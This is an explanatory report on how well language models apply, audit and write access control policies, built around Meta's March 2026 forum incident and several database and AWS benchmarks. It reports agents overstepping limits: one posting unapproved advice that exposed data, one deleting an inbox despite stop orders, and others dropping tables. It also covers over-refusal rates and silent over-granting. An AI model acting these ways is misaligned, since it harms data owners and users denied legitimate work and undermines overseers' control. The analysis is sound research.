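# Can language model agents reason correctly about an organization's access control policies?

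## Access control, and an AI's advice that exposed data at Meta

Access control determines who may see or change what on a computer system. An organization writes rules, and software checks each attempt to open a file or run a command against them before allowing it. Language models now answer employees' questions about restricted material, open files and run commands using employees' own access permissions, and help engineers write the rules. In March 2026, bad advice from a language model exposed sensitive data inside Meta.

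A Meta software engineer was using an in-house AI agent (a language model with tools for taking actions on its own) to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which broke the story from internal communications and an incident report, wrote that the agent posted its answer in the forum without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reported that only the engineer should have seen the answer. The colleague followed the advice, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, and for nearly two hours some engineers could access systems they weren't authorized to see. The systems held company and user data.

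Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its internal scale. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled", and Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reported that Meta said nothing had leaked outside the company. Engadget cited a source who said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access. That is weaker than a finding that nobody viewed the data, and Meta has not described how it checked.

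Clayton defended the agent by saying that it only answered a question and that a human could have given the same bad advice. A footer on the post identified the author as a bot, the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this, and further checks by the engineer who acted on the advice would have prevented the exposure. The Verge objected that a human might have tested the advice before sharing it. Both points seem fair. But a label warning that a machine wrote the advice does not help the reader find the mistake in it, and an engineer who needs to ask how to do something is poorly equipped to foresee the other effects of following the answer.

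The most important fact missing from the public record is which setting the employee changed. It may have been a list of group members, the sharing option on a data store, or something few engineers would think of as a permission. Meta has also not published the question, the answer, or whether the agent could see the permissions then in force. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report mentioned further, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach, so the advice alone may not have been enough to cause it. Accounts vary on smaller details. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent, ended up exposing user data* reports that the exposure lasted more than two hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* is dated 18 March, when Meta confirmed the story to The Information, but the exposure happened the week before.

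These gaps limit what anyone can conclude about the model. The agent reasoned badly if it could see the relevant permissions and still missed that its advice would expose data. If it had never seen them, it could not have worked out the right answer, and it should have asked about them or warned the reader to check who would gain access.

### The agent did not change any permissions

In a common retelling, the agent itself opened access to the data. Landes, in *Meta’s AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident*, lists as a key point that an "autonomous system granted inappropriate employee access". ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script* says that the content of the forum post opened access to the data, without explaining how. VentureBeat wrote that the agent "operated with privileged access" and treated the case as a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that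 someone tricks into misusing its authority. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* does not distinguish the advice from the unapproved action.

The confusion probably comes from the first sentence of The Information's story, which reported that the agent caused the exposure "by taking action without approval". The unapproved action was the forum post, and a person then carried out the step that exposed the data.

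The evidence for this version comes partly from Clayton's statement, and Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, wondered whether Meta had reasons to play the incident down, or even up. But the spokesperson is not the only source for the order of events. The Information had seen the incident report and internal messages, and it also reported that the agent analyzed the question and posted advice. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, rightly concluded in ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a human who trusted its output.

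The two versions call for different remedies. VentureBeat recommended an inventory of agents, credentials that expire quickly, and checks on what an agent does after it has logged in. These are sensible precautions against an agent that misuses its access, but they would have done little at Meta, where the agent needed only the ability to post on a forum and an employee, presumably with the authority to do so, made the change. Holding the post for approval would have prevented the exposure only if the first engineer had spotted the error, and it is not clear that this engineer meant to keep the answer private.

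### The vocabulary of access control

An access request is one attempt by a principal, such as an employee, a program or an AI agent, to perform an action on a resource in given circumstances. The action might be reading, editing, deleting or sharing, and the resource might be a file, a database table or a server. Circumstances include the time, the network and the device. If Priya tries to read the March payroll file from a company laptop and then tries to edit it, she makes two different requests, and the policy may well allow one and deny the other.

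An access control policy is a set of rules that determines which access requests a system allows or denies. The system first establishes who is making the request, for instance by checking a password or cryptographic key, which is called authentication. It then applies the policy to decide whether to allow the request, which is called authorization. A system that identifies everyone correctly can still let the wrong people in if its rules are wrong. Large organizations manage these identities, rules and decisions through identity and access management (IAM) systems, especially in cloud services.

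Few organizations could keep a separate list of permissions for every employee, so most use some form of role-based access control (RBAC). An administrator attaches permissions to roles such as "payroll clerk" or "database administrator" and then assigns people to those roles. A new payroll clerk receives one role instead of forty permissions. However, an administrator who adds a permission to a role to help one person gives it to everyone who holds that role.

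Two conventions decide what happens when no rule matches a request or when matching rules conflict. Under default deny, the system denies any request that matches no rule. Under deny-overrides, it denies any request that matches both an allow rule and a deny rule, regardless of the rules' order or how specific the allow rule is. If A is the set of requests that match at least one allow rule, and D is the set that match at least one deny rule, then a policy with both conventions allows exactly the requests in A that are not in D, written A \ D.

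For example, an invented company has a sales folder that contains a contracts folder, and it has only two access rules. Rule 1 allows anyone with the analyst role to read any file in the sales folder, including its subfolders. Rule 2 denies anyone without the finance role every action on files in the contracts folder.

| Access request | Matches the allow rule? | Matches the deny rule? | Result |
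|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst outside finance reads the quarterly sales figures | Yes | No | Allowed |
| An analyst outside finance edits the quarterly sales figures | No | No | Denied by default |
| An analyst outside finance reads a supplier contract | Yes | Yes | Denied, because deny overrides |
| A finance employee without the analyst role reads a supplier contract | No | No | Denied by default |

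In the last row, Rule 2 exempts the finance role from a prohibition but doesn't grant it permission. The finance employee still needs an allow rule, and this policy has none that applies. This row is easy to get wrong because the exemption can be mistaken for a permission.

Amazon's cloud IAM follows both conventions, but not every system does. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches and ignore the rest, so the order of the rules matters. The role-based scheme in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has no deny rules. The same pair of rules can therefore have different effects in different products, and a person or model that applies one system's conventions to another will make mistakes even after reading every rule correctly.

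Three further ideas concern what a policy should contain.

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should get only the permissions its task requires. For example, a program that produces a weekly sales report should be able to read the sales table but not delete it. This limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks, because a program cannot misuse a permission it lacks.

Under the need-to-know rule, people may access information only if their current task requires it, even if they have sufficient clearance. An investigator cleared to see every personnel file may not read the file of a neighbor who is not under investigation. Applying the rule requires knowing what a person is currently working on, which a list of roles often doesn't include.

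Data classification means labelling information by how much harm its disclosure would do, with labels such as "public", "internal" and "restricted". Administrators can then write handling rules for each label instead of for each document. The label determines how carefully people must handle a document, but doesn't by itself determine who needs to read it.

### Three jobs for a model

"Reasoning about access control" covers at least three jobs that an organization may give a language model, and they go wrong in different ways.

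One task for a model is to apply a fixed policy to a request. An employee might ask whether a contractor may open a design file, or ask a question whose answer is partly in documents the employee isn't allowed to read. The model can err by allowing a request that the policy denies (a false permit) or by denying one that the policy allows (an over-refusal). A false permit leaks information if the model itself holds the restricted text and controls whether it is revealed. If other software enforces the policy, a false permit only misinforms the employee, who will find the file locked.

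Agents also act with delegated permissions, using an employee's credentials or an account of their own. The software that guards each resource checks an agent's requests as it would check anyone's, but it does not stop actions that the policy allows and nobody wanted. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team of three developers who let coding agents run commands without individual approval because the confirmations slowed them down. The agents' environments also contained credentials for the live production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued commands that delete whole database tables. Both targets were scratch tables that a developer had just made and meant to rebuild, so nothing of value was lost, and a review found that the actions were authorized. But nothing in the setup would have distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before the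 command ran. The paper presents this as an anonymized anecdote and does not estimate how common such setups are. The case still illustrates the principle of least privilege, because the agents could destroy live data, a power that debugging did not obviously require.

Meta had a case of this kind too, a month before the forum incident. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had asked an agent built on the open-source platform OpenClaw to review an email inbox and to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages and continued despite repeated orders to stop. VentureBeat, which could not verify the episode, reported Yue's explanation that the agent had lost the safety instructions when its software compressed a long working history. The mail system did not block the deletions because the agent had permission to delete mail. Press reports often present this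 incident and the forum incident together as cases of rogue agents, which helps to explain why readers thought the forum agent had also acted on the data directly.

The remaining job is to advise on a permission change or write one, so the model's output helps determine the next policy. A change widens access if it allows any request that the old policy denied, and often that is its purpose. The typical error is over-granting, which means widening access more than the purpose requires.

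Suppose that an analyst at the invented company, outside finance, needs to read one supplier contract and asks a model for help. Adding a rule that allows this analyst to read this contract does nothing, because rule 2 still denies the request and deny overrides allow. Deleting rule 2 works, but it also lets all 300 analysts outside finance read all 2,000 contracts, which creates 600,000 new combinations of reader and file when the analyst asked for one. Adding an exception to rule 2 for this analyst and this contract also works, and it grants only the access the analyst needs. The contract opens after either change, so the analyst can't tell them apart by opening it, and someone has to check what other people can now do.

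The Meta case belongs here because an employee followed the agent's advice, and requests that had failed before then succeeded. Nobody outside the company knows what the setting was, but the classification depends on the effect of the advice, not on where the setting is located. The agent's task may even have been harder than the one in the invented case. The reports describe the forum post only as a technical question. If the post did not mention permissions, the agent would have had to notice without prompting that its answer affected them.

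Enforcement software doesn't protect against this kind of error. It blocks an agent with delegated permissions from doing what the policy forbids, but if an authorized employee changes the policy on bad advice, it applies the new rules and lets the extra people in. Gidi Cohen, whose company Bonfy.AI sells data-security software, told Knowles that neither the engineer nor the agent at Meta had any lasting notion of who should see the data. Cohen has a product to sell and gave no sign of inside knowledge, but his diagnosis is plausible. A policy records who can see the data, and an adviser also needs to know whether those people should see it.

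For the same reason, success at one job does not imply success at another. A model could correctly answer that rule 2 keeps the analyst out of the contract, and then recommend deleting rule 2. Answering requires checking one request against one policy, whereas recommending a change requires comparing two policies over every possible request. A record of using delegated permissions without incident is even weaker evidence of skill at other jobs, because it may reflect narrow credentials more than good judgment. An agent that can only read one folder cannot delete a database, however poorly it understands the rules. Conversely, a model that writes excellent policies can still lose an instruction halfway through a long task and use its valid permissions to empty an inbox.

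## Deciding whether a single request is allowed

The simplest task for a model is to apply a fixed policy to one access request. The model receives a role's permissions and a request from someone with that role, and must answer permit or deny. Most of the useful evidence comes from databases, because a database query specifies exactly which data it reads, so software can work out the correct decision. In a text-to-SQL system, a person asks a question in English and a language model translates it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Researchers give the model a list of what the person's role may read, then check whether it answers the permitted questions and refuses the others.

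Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, give an exact condition. Let T_u be the set of tables that user u may read, and C_u(t) the set of columns that u may read in table t. A query y complies with the policy if

tab(y) ⊆ T_u, and col(y, t) ⊆ C_u(t) for every table t in tab(y),

where tab(y) is the set of tables the query uses and col(y, t) is the set of columns it uses in table t. In words, every table and every column that the query touches must be on the list. One forbidden column makes the whole query non-compliant.

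Suppose tutors at a university may read three columns of the students table (number, name and year) and two columns of the enrolments table (student number and course). They may not read the email column of the students table.

| Question | Columns the query uses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which students are in their second year? | Name, year | Permit |
| Which students take chemistry? | Name, both student numbers, course | Permit |
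| What are the chemistry students' email addresses? | Email, both student numbers, course | Deny |
| How many students have no email address on file? | Email | Deny |

The last question is tricky because its answer is a harmless number, but the database has to read the forbidden column to produce it. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, apply the same rule and count every column that a query uses to join, filter, group or sort, even if the column doesn't appear in the answer. Cloud policies add wildcards and conditions, but the task is still to decide whether one request falls inside a permitted set.

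Some questions have more than one correct query. The university might also keep a headcount for each course, so that a tutor could learn the size of the chemistry class from either table. Klisura and colleagues define the right decision as permitting the request if any compliant query answers the question. Fei and colleagues check only the reference query that came with each question, and the labels in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* seem to work the same way. A model can therefore lose marks for using a permitted query when the reference query uses a forbidden column.

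Giving a tutor the email addresses is a false permit, and refusing a tutor the list of chemistry students is an over-refusal. Klisura and colleagues measure both errors by scoring the model's refusals. Precision (P) is the share of the model's refusals that were correct, so over-refusals lower it. Recall (R) is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused, so false permits lower it. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R) and ranges from 0 to 1. A useless model can score fairly well. If the policy forbids half of the requests, a model that refuses everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

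### Worse than guessing on OrgAccess

OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark, covers a much wider range of workplace rules than database permissions. Its developers worked with a panel of industry professionals to choose 40 permission types, including limits by location, expiry dates for contractors, spending thresholds and emergency overrides. Each item describes a role, its permissions and a request in plain English, and the model must answer "full", "partial" or "rejected". The benchmark has 70,000 items: 40,000 with one permission, 10,000 with three and 20,000 with five.

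GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both leading models in 2025, had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.86 on the three answers when an item had one permission. With five permissions, every score was between 0.24 and 0.28. The developers concluded that models could not work out how several permissions interact, and that larger models would not fix this.

But these scores are too low to support that conclusion. Picking one of three answers at random is right a third of the time, however the correct answers are distributed, so an uneven mix of correct answers cannot explain accuracy below that. If a model gives one answer per item, its accuracy is a weighted average of the three F1 scores, so GPT-4.1 must have been right on 25% to 27% of the five-permission items. Ten smaller models were right on 13% to 22%. If five permissions merely confused a model, its accuracy should fall toward a third. For its accuracy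 to be well below a third, its answers must differ from the answer key in some regular way, unless the scoring software failed to recognize many of them.

Much of the suspicion should fall on the answer key. Mistral Small 3.1, a mid-sized open model, drafted the items together with their expected answers and explanations. Experts then rated the explanations for all 20,000 five-permission items, and about 750 items (just under 4%) were corrected or replaced as a result. When the same model was tested on those items, its answers matched the key on 22% of them. That is a poor sign for a key that people changed so little, though it doesn't prove the key wrong, because writing a question around a planned answer is easier than solving one.

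Some of the examples that the developers chose to publish have plainly wrong or inconsistent answers. A recruitment contractor who may view candidates' profiles and schedule interviews asks to rewrite a job description and publish it. The expected answer is "partial", but the explanation beneath it concludes that the request "must be rejected". In another example, an IT intern has to change passwords every 30 days, and the expected answer relies on reading this as a ban on viewing logs more than 30 days old. Two similar requests also have different expected answers. A junior analyst who may see only masked card numbers asks for a transaction's details, including the full card number, and the expected answer is "rejected". A data analyst who may see only masked personal data asks to export financial figures with customer identifiers, and the expected answer is "partial". Each of these examples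 illustrates a single permission type, where the correct answer should be easiest to establish.

The "partial" answer causes much of this trouble. An item often combines several access requests, such as reports for the United States, Colombia and Brazil, when the person may see only the first two. A real system would decide each request separately. OrgAccess requires one verdict for the whole set, and its answer key is inconsistent about when one forbidden request means the whole set should be denied.

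Klisura and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess again and got very different results. The benchmark's developers had found that models overused "partial", but in the new run, which used a different prompt, GPT-4o-mini hardly ever gave that answer correctly and leaned toward rejection. On the five-permission items, its F1 for "rejected" rose from 0.19 in the original test to 0.55, while its F1 for "full" fell from 0.17 to zero. When one model's scores change this much between prompts, the benchmark measures how the model interprets the three labels at least as much as how it reasons about permissions. The hardest OrgAccess items are therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4.1 could combine five rules, and they don't show that it couldn't.

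### A second model as checker

Database tests avoid most of these problems because software computes the answer key. Klisura and colleagues built two datasets, Spider-ACL and BIRD-ACL, from Spider and BIRD, two established collections of database questions. Spider covers many fairly simple databases, and BIRD has larger and messier ones. They gave each database four roles. The first may read everything, the second only some tables, the third every table but only some columns, and the fourth very little. A program picked the visible tables and columns at random, within limits that keep the database usable. A model therefore has to read the access control list, because it can't guess the right decision from what a job would plausibly require.

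The tests covered four small models, all from early 2025 or earlier. In the single-step version, a model sees the database layout, the permissions and the question, and either writes a query or refuses. In the two-step version, one model writes the query without seeing the permissions. A second model then explains what the query does, lists the tables and columns it uses, and decides whether the user may run it. None of the models saw worked examples in the runs below.

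| Model that writes the query | Refusal F1 on BIRD, single step | GPT-4o-mini checks the query | The same model checks its own query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B distilled version | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The stronger models clearly benefited from separating the two steps. GPT-4o-mini made fewer errors of both kinds when it checked a finished query. Its recall rose from 0.76 to 0.95, so it let through 5% of forbidden requests instead of 24%, and its precision rose from 0.65 to 0.78. Separation probably helps because the wording of a question doesn't always show which columns are needed to answer it. Fei and colleagues give the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments have the highest sales revenue per employee. The question sounds like it is about sales, but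 the query has to read the employees table, which the analyst isn't allowed to access. The finished query includes that table by name.

For Llama and Mistral, most of the improvement in the third column came from having GPT-4o-mini make the decision. When they checked their own queries, they refused nearly everything, with a recall above 0.9 and a precision of about 0.5. Their scores of 0.67 and 0.65 are about what a model would get by refusing every request if half of the requests were forbidden. Klisura and colleagues split their training data evenly between allowed and forbidden requests but don't report the split for the test set.

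Two steps consistently beat one only when the prompts had no worked examples, although the paper makes the claim without that limit. With examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.72 on BIRD with a checker and 0.78 without one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more reliably. Without it, GPT-4o-mini's F1 on Spider fell from 0.83 to 0.74 in the single-step version and from 0.88 to 0.80 with a checker. Some mistakes did not come from misreading permissions. Mistral sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the query anyway, which would be a false permit in any system that passes on the whole reply.

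Every method did worse on longer policies. The researchers sorted BIRD's policies into three groups, which averaged about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters. With GPT-4o-mini as both writer and checker, F1 fell from 0.90 on the short policies to 0.79 on the medium ones and 0.69 on the long ones. The single-step version with examples fell from 0.81 on the short policies to 0.63 on the long ones.

It is less clear whether long policies cause leaks or needless refusals. Klisura and colleagues report that the two-step system's false-permit rate rose from 5.5% to 33% as policies grew longer, but they also report a recall of 0.974 on the longest policies, which would mean it permitted only 2.6% of forbidden requests. These figures contradict each other, and the 33% is more doubtful because the published F1 is consistent with the recall. Precision fell from 0.86 to 0.53 over the same range, so if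 the recall is correct, longer policies mainly made the system refuse too many permitted requests.

Once a query exists, however, an ordinary program can check it without a language model by parsing it, listing its tables and columns, and comparing them with the role's permissions. Fei and colleagues produced their answer key this way. Such a program's accuracy doesn't fall as the policy gets longer. A language model is a reasonable checker for requests that aren't in a formal language, such as a request to summarize a folder of documents, but for SQL it is an unreliable substitute for a short program.

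The first model's judgment still matters with that code in place. Fei and colleagues point out that a database can block a forbidden query but leave the employee with only an error message. The check also does not measure whether a permitted query would have answered the question, or how often the model refuses questions it could have answered.

### Stronger models on harder databases

Fei and colleagues' benchmark, published in July 2026, tests considerably stronger models. Its 21,502 items cover 53 databases from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, the last of which imitates work in large companies and includes commands that change data. A language model invented plausible job roles and permissions for each database, and four people with database expertise reviewed them. The researchers added two or three broad "data operator" roles per database with random gaps in their access, so again the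 job title often doesn't show what is allowed.

The table shows violations and over-refusals as percentages of all requests, including those that the model handled correctly.

| Model | Spider: violations / over-refusals | BIRD: violations / over-refusals | LiveSQLBench: violations / over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 0.7 | 17.8 / 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 8.6 |
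| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 / 2.1 | 21.2 / 0.9 | 35.3 / 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49.7 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.8 |

The newest of these models date from 2025, so newer models may do much better. The results show a wide gap between models that take the permissions into account and models that ignore them. Qwen2.5-Coder refused almost no requests on Spider and BIRD, so its violation rates there are close to the share of requests that the policies forbid.

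Fei and colleagues observe that violations outnumber over-refusals, but this is partly because forbidden requests outnumber permitted ones. On LiveSQLBench, the policies forbid about three quarters of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused roughly a third of the permitted requests, while the share of forbidden requests it failed to refuse was at most about 18%. An employee's legitimate question was therefore more likely to be handled wrongly than a forbidden one.

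Violations also include more than leaks, because Fei and colleagues count any query the model writes for a request it should have refused, even if the query touches only permitted columns. In their breakdown for five models on BIRD, GPT-5-mini had about 194 violations per run of 1,534 questions, but only about 69 of them used a real column that the role was not allowed to read. In about 126 cases the query used only permitted columns, so the database would have run it without exposing anything forbidden. Most of these queries probably answered a slightly different question from the one asked. That is a fault, since someone who asks about salaries and receives figures on job grades may not notice the switch, but it isn't a breach. Weaker models exposed more. For example, DeepSeek V3.2's "Coder" version tried to read forbidden columns in about 495 of the 1,534 cases.

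The paper's claim that models comply less as questions get harder also needs adjusting, because harder questions use more columns and so more of them run into a forbidden one. GPT-5's violation rate on BIRD rose from 9.4% on simple questions to 13.3% on the most challenging. A Llama-based model that never refused had violation rates of 61% and 81% on the same two groups, which is roughly how often the policies forbade the request. Relative to those rates, GPT-5 failed to refuse at most 15% of forbidden requests in the simple group and 16% in the challenging group, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure fell from 12% to 10%. The difficulty of the SQL hardly affected these two models' decisions, although it did affect whether their queries were correct. The same objection applies to the finding that violations rise with the number of tables a query joins.

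Hiding forbidden columns from a model can reduce violations or increase them. When Fei and colleagues tried this on BIRD, the violation rate fell from 50% to 40% for DeepSeek's Coder version but more than doubled for GPT-5-mini, from 12.7% to 26.8%. A model given the full layout can check whether a column the question needs, such as salary, is on the role's list. When the column is missing from the layout, the model has less reason to refuse and tends to answer using the remaining columns. GPT-5-mini even named real forbidden columns more often when they were hidden, in 144 cases instead of 69. Perhaps the names were easy to predict, or the model had memorized them, since BIRD is a public dataset. Hiding the columns still makes sense as a way to keep their names secret, but it doesn't help the model determine when to refuse.

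Reasoning seems to help here, as it did in the earlier study. DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning version had violations on 8.8% of BIRD requests, compared with 49.9% for the Coder version. Fei and colleagues nevertheless suggest that training a model to reason about SQL can weaken its refusals. They compare a Snowflake reasoning model with Qwen2.5-Coder, the model Snowflake built it from. On Spider and BIRD, however, neither model refused more than a handful of requests, so there were few refusals to weaken. They also print a case in which the Snowflake model wrote that a request required changing audit records, then produced a query that only read them. They interpret this as a refusal that was present in the reasoning but missing from the answer. But the printed reasoning never mentions permissions, and the model may have just produced the wrong kind of query.

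A small additional test, with 298 items from five Spider databases, restricted rows as well as columns. For example, a manager might be allowed to see only one region's records. GPT-5 had violations on 2.2% of requests and over-refusals on 9.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had violations on 2.8% and over-refusals on 9.9%. On Spider's ordinary column rules, both models had more violations than over-refusals. The test is too small to establish much, but it suggests that a stronger model may become more cautious when it has to work out which records a rule covers.

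### Training a model to refuse

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task, so that it follows permissions without a separate checker. Klisura and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using questions from Spider with permissions attached. On new Spider questions, Mistral reached a refusal F1 of 0.93, better than any two-step system in the study. On BIRD, which neither model had trained on, Mistral scored 0.66 and Llama scored 0.65. Refusing every request would score about the same if half of them were forbidden. The researchers kept the test questions and the pairings of database and role out of the training data, but a model could have trained on the same database under a different role, which may partly explain the Spider result.

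Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern with different models. Before fine-tuning, a Llama-based SQL model refused almost none of Spider's forbidden requests. Afterwards it refused 91% of them, but it also refused about two fifths of the permitted ones. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same kind of data refused 87% of forbidden requests on BIRD and about a third of permitted ones. On LiveSQLBench, the share of permitted requests it answered with a correct and compliant query fell from 10.5% to 3.5%. The model had learned to refuse more often, but not to tell which requests to refuse in an unfamiliar database.

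*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) applies this kind of training outside databases, teaching models to answer according to the asker's role. Another option, without further training, is to put a few worked examples in the prompt, half of them permitted and half forbidden. Fei and colleagues tried two, four and six examples on LiveSQLBench. The examples helped Gemma 3 27B slightly, made almost no difference to GPT-5-mini, and made DeepSeek's Coder version worse.

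## Knowing everything a policy allows

Before publishing a policy, an administrator needs to know every request it will allow. Over-granting tends to involve requests that nobody thought to try, so checking requests one at a time can easily miss it. In the notation introduced earlier, a policy allows the set A \ D. To know the policy, the administrator must be able to describe this whole set, not just judge whether a given request belongs to it.

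The set of actions a policy allows is often far too large to list, because cloud policies identify files by patterns. A pattern that covers every file name ending in ".mp3" also covers files that nobody has created yet.

### How a deny rule can publish an album

A policy in Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is a list of statements. Each statement has an effect, either Allow or Deny, and specifies principals, actions and resources. For example, the action s3:GetObject means reading a file from S3, Amazon's file storage service. A statement may also add conditions, and it applies to a request only if every part matches.

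Two wildcards make statements shorter but harder to read. An asterisk stands for any string of characters, and a question mark stands for any single character. The resource "reports/\*" covers every file whose path begins with "reports/", including files in subfolders and files added later.

A statement can also list exceptions with the element NotResource, which, according to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, matches every resource except the ones listed. In the document's example, a payroll team's policy denies all S3 actions on everything except the payroll folder, but the team still needs an allow rule to open that folder. NotResource is much more dangerous in an Allow statement. If a statement allows all actions on everything except one storage area, the people it applies to can write themselves a new policy that opens that area too.

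*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) shows how these elements interact. A musician starts with two statements, one that allows everyone to read any file and one that denies everyone the same access. Because AWS applies deny-overrides, this policy allows nothing. The musician then replaces the deny statement's resource, "\*", with a NotResource list of two patterns, mp3s/A1/\*.mp3 and lyrics/A1/\*.txt.

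Let U be all requests to read a file, and let S be the requests to read files that match either pattern. The allow statement matches everything in U. The edited deny statement matches U \ S, which is every read request except those in S. The policy allows what remains:

U \ (U \ S) = S.

The edit therefore made exactly two groups of files public, although the musician did not change the allow statement. The table applies the new policy to some invented file names.

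| File | Matches the allow statement? | Matches the deny statement? | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mp3s/A1/track01.mp3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| lyrics/A1/track01.txt | Yes | No | Yes |
| mp3s/A1/cover.jpg | Yes | Yes | No |
| mp3s/A2/track01.mp3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| mp3s/A1/unreleased/demo.mp3 | Yes | No | Yes |

A musician who tested the first four files would conclude that the policy worked. But the fifth file is public, because the asterisk also matches the slash between folders. Someone checking files one at a time would find this problem only if they thought to test that file. A description of the whole set ("anything under mp3s/A1/ that ends in .mp3") gives a reader a fair chance of noticing it.

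### Explaining a policy and rebuilding it

Vatsa and colleagues used 587 AWS policies to test whether models understand whole policies. A model explained each policy in English. In a fresh session, it wrote a new policy from that explanation alone, then explained the new policy. Software translated the original and new policies into logic and checked whether they allowed exactly the same requests. In a separate task, the model saw the original policy and predicted the decision on 20 requests, ten of which the policy allowed.

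The table gives the results for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation consistency | The text of the two explanations | 90.7–96.0% |
| Semantic equivalence | The requests that the original and rebuilt policies allow | 86.4–93.7% or 36.0–93.7% |
| Request prediction | The model's predictions and the correct decisions | 59.1–67.9% |

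Even the best model, Grok 3, was wrong on about six requests in 20, compared with about ten for guessing. The score combines false permits with over-refusals, so it doesn't show which were more common.

The paper gives two ranges for reasoning models' semantic equivalence scores, 86.4–93.7% in one sentence and 36.0–93.7% in the next. Other models scored 15.4–45.8%. The paper also calls Claude an outlier, with consistent explanations but weak reconstruction, so Claude most likely scored 36.0% and was left out of the narrower range. In that case, one reasoning model did no better than some models without reasoning. An earlier version of the paper mentions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done worse on the comprehension task. It also reports a small test in which the newer Claude Sonnet 4 correctly rebuilt 36 of 41 policies (88%), so the weakness was probably specific to the older model.

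The high consistency scores are weak evidence of understanding. Each score is calculated by turning two explanations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring how closely the lists align. Texts that discuss the same subject in similar words score highly, so two explanations that differ only on whether a rule covers one folder or all of them would still look nearly identical.

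More strangely, Grok 3 rebuilt 93.7% of the policies correctly but correctly predicted the outcomes of only 67.9% of the requests. Vatsa and colleagues suggest that describing a formal policy is easier than writing one. This would explain Claude's results but not Grok 3's, because Grok 3 was much better at writing policies than at applying them. A simpler explanation is that a model can often rebuild a policy by nearly transcribing it. It could describe the musician's policy as denying access to everything except two patterns, then turn that sentence back into a NotResource list, without working out which files were public. Predicting the outcome of a request requires working that out. If this is right, a successful round trip shows that the explanation preserved the rules, but it is weak evidence that the model understood their combined effect.

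Failed round trips are also hard to interpret. The researchers argue that using the model's own explanation as the specification removes ambiguity. But even the model's own explanation can be vague or leave out a condition, and the equivalence check would not distinguish a flawed explanation from a mistake in rebuilding the policy. The 587 policies may also be less varied than they seem. They come from Quacky, a research collection with 41 original policies taken from user forums, and the others appear to be altered copies.

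### Policies that are nearly right

Vatsa and colleagues describe two ways a model's policy can be plausible but too broad. They give examples of both but do not estimate how common either is.

Semantic drift occurs when a policy matches the general idea of a request but not its exact limits. For example, an administrator asks a model to "allow developers read access to project files", meaning the files in project-data. The model writes the pattern "project-\*" instead of "project-data/\*". Developers can now read the intended files and also a folder called project-salaries, if one exists.

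A model over-generalizes from examples when it treats a few named cases as a broader category. For example, the administrator mentions S3 buckets (top-level storage containers) for logs and backups, and the model allows access to any bucket with "log" or "backup" in its name, which would include buckets called "catalog" and "blog-drafts".

The model may not be entirely to blame. The request for access to project files doesn't mention project-data, so even perfect knowledge of AWS syntax wouldn't reveal the right boundary. The model's mistake is choosing a boundary without asking or disclosing that it has done so.

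An earlier experiment shows how much depends on the information in the prompt. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) asked GPT-4 to write AWS policies from three kinds of specification: a list of individual requests to allow or deny, a loose prose description, and a structured notation resembling a database query. For the prose and the notation, a software engineer wrote a specification for each of 47 reference policies, 40 of them from AWS user forums, and the researchers compared GPT-4's policy with the reference.

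When given a prose description, GPT-4 usually produced a policy that allowed some requests the reference policy denied and denied some that it allowed. The researchers inspected these policies, found them too broad, and attributed this to imprecise descriptions. When given the structured notation, GPT-4 produced a precise policy in most cases.

The notation also included facts that the prose lacked. In the prose version of the printed example, Alice should be able to read objects in "the public bucket". The structured version gives the bucket's actual name, public-bucket. GPT-4 could not have known that name from the prose, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of structure from the benefit of the extra facts.

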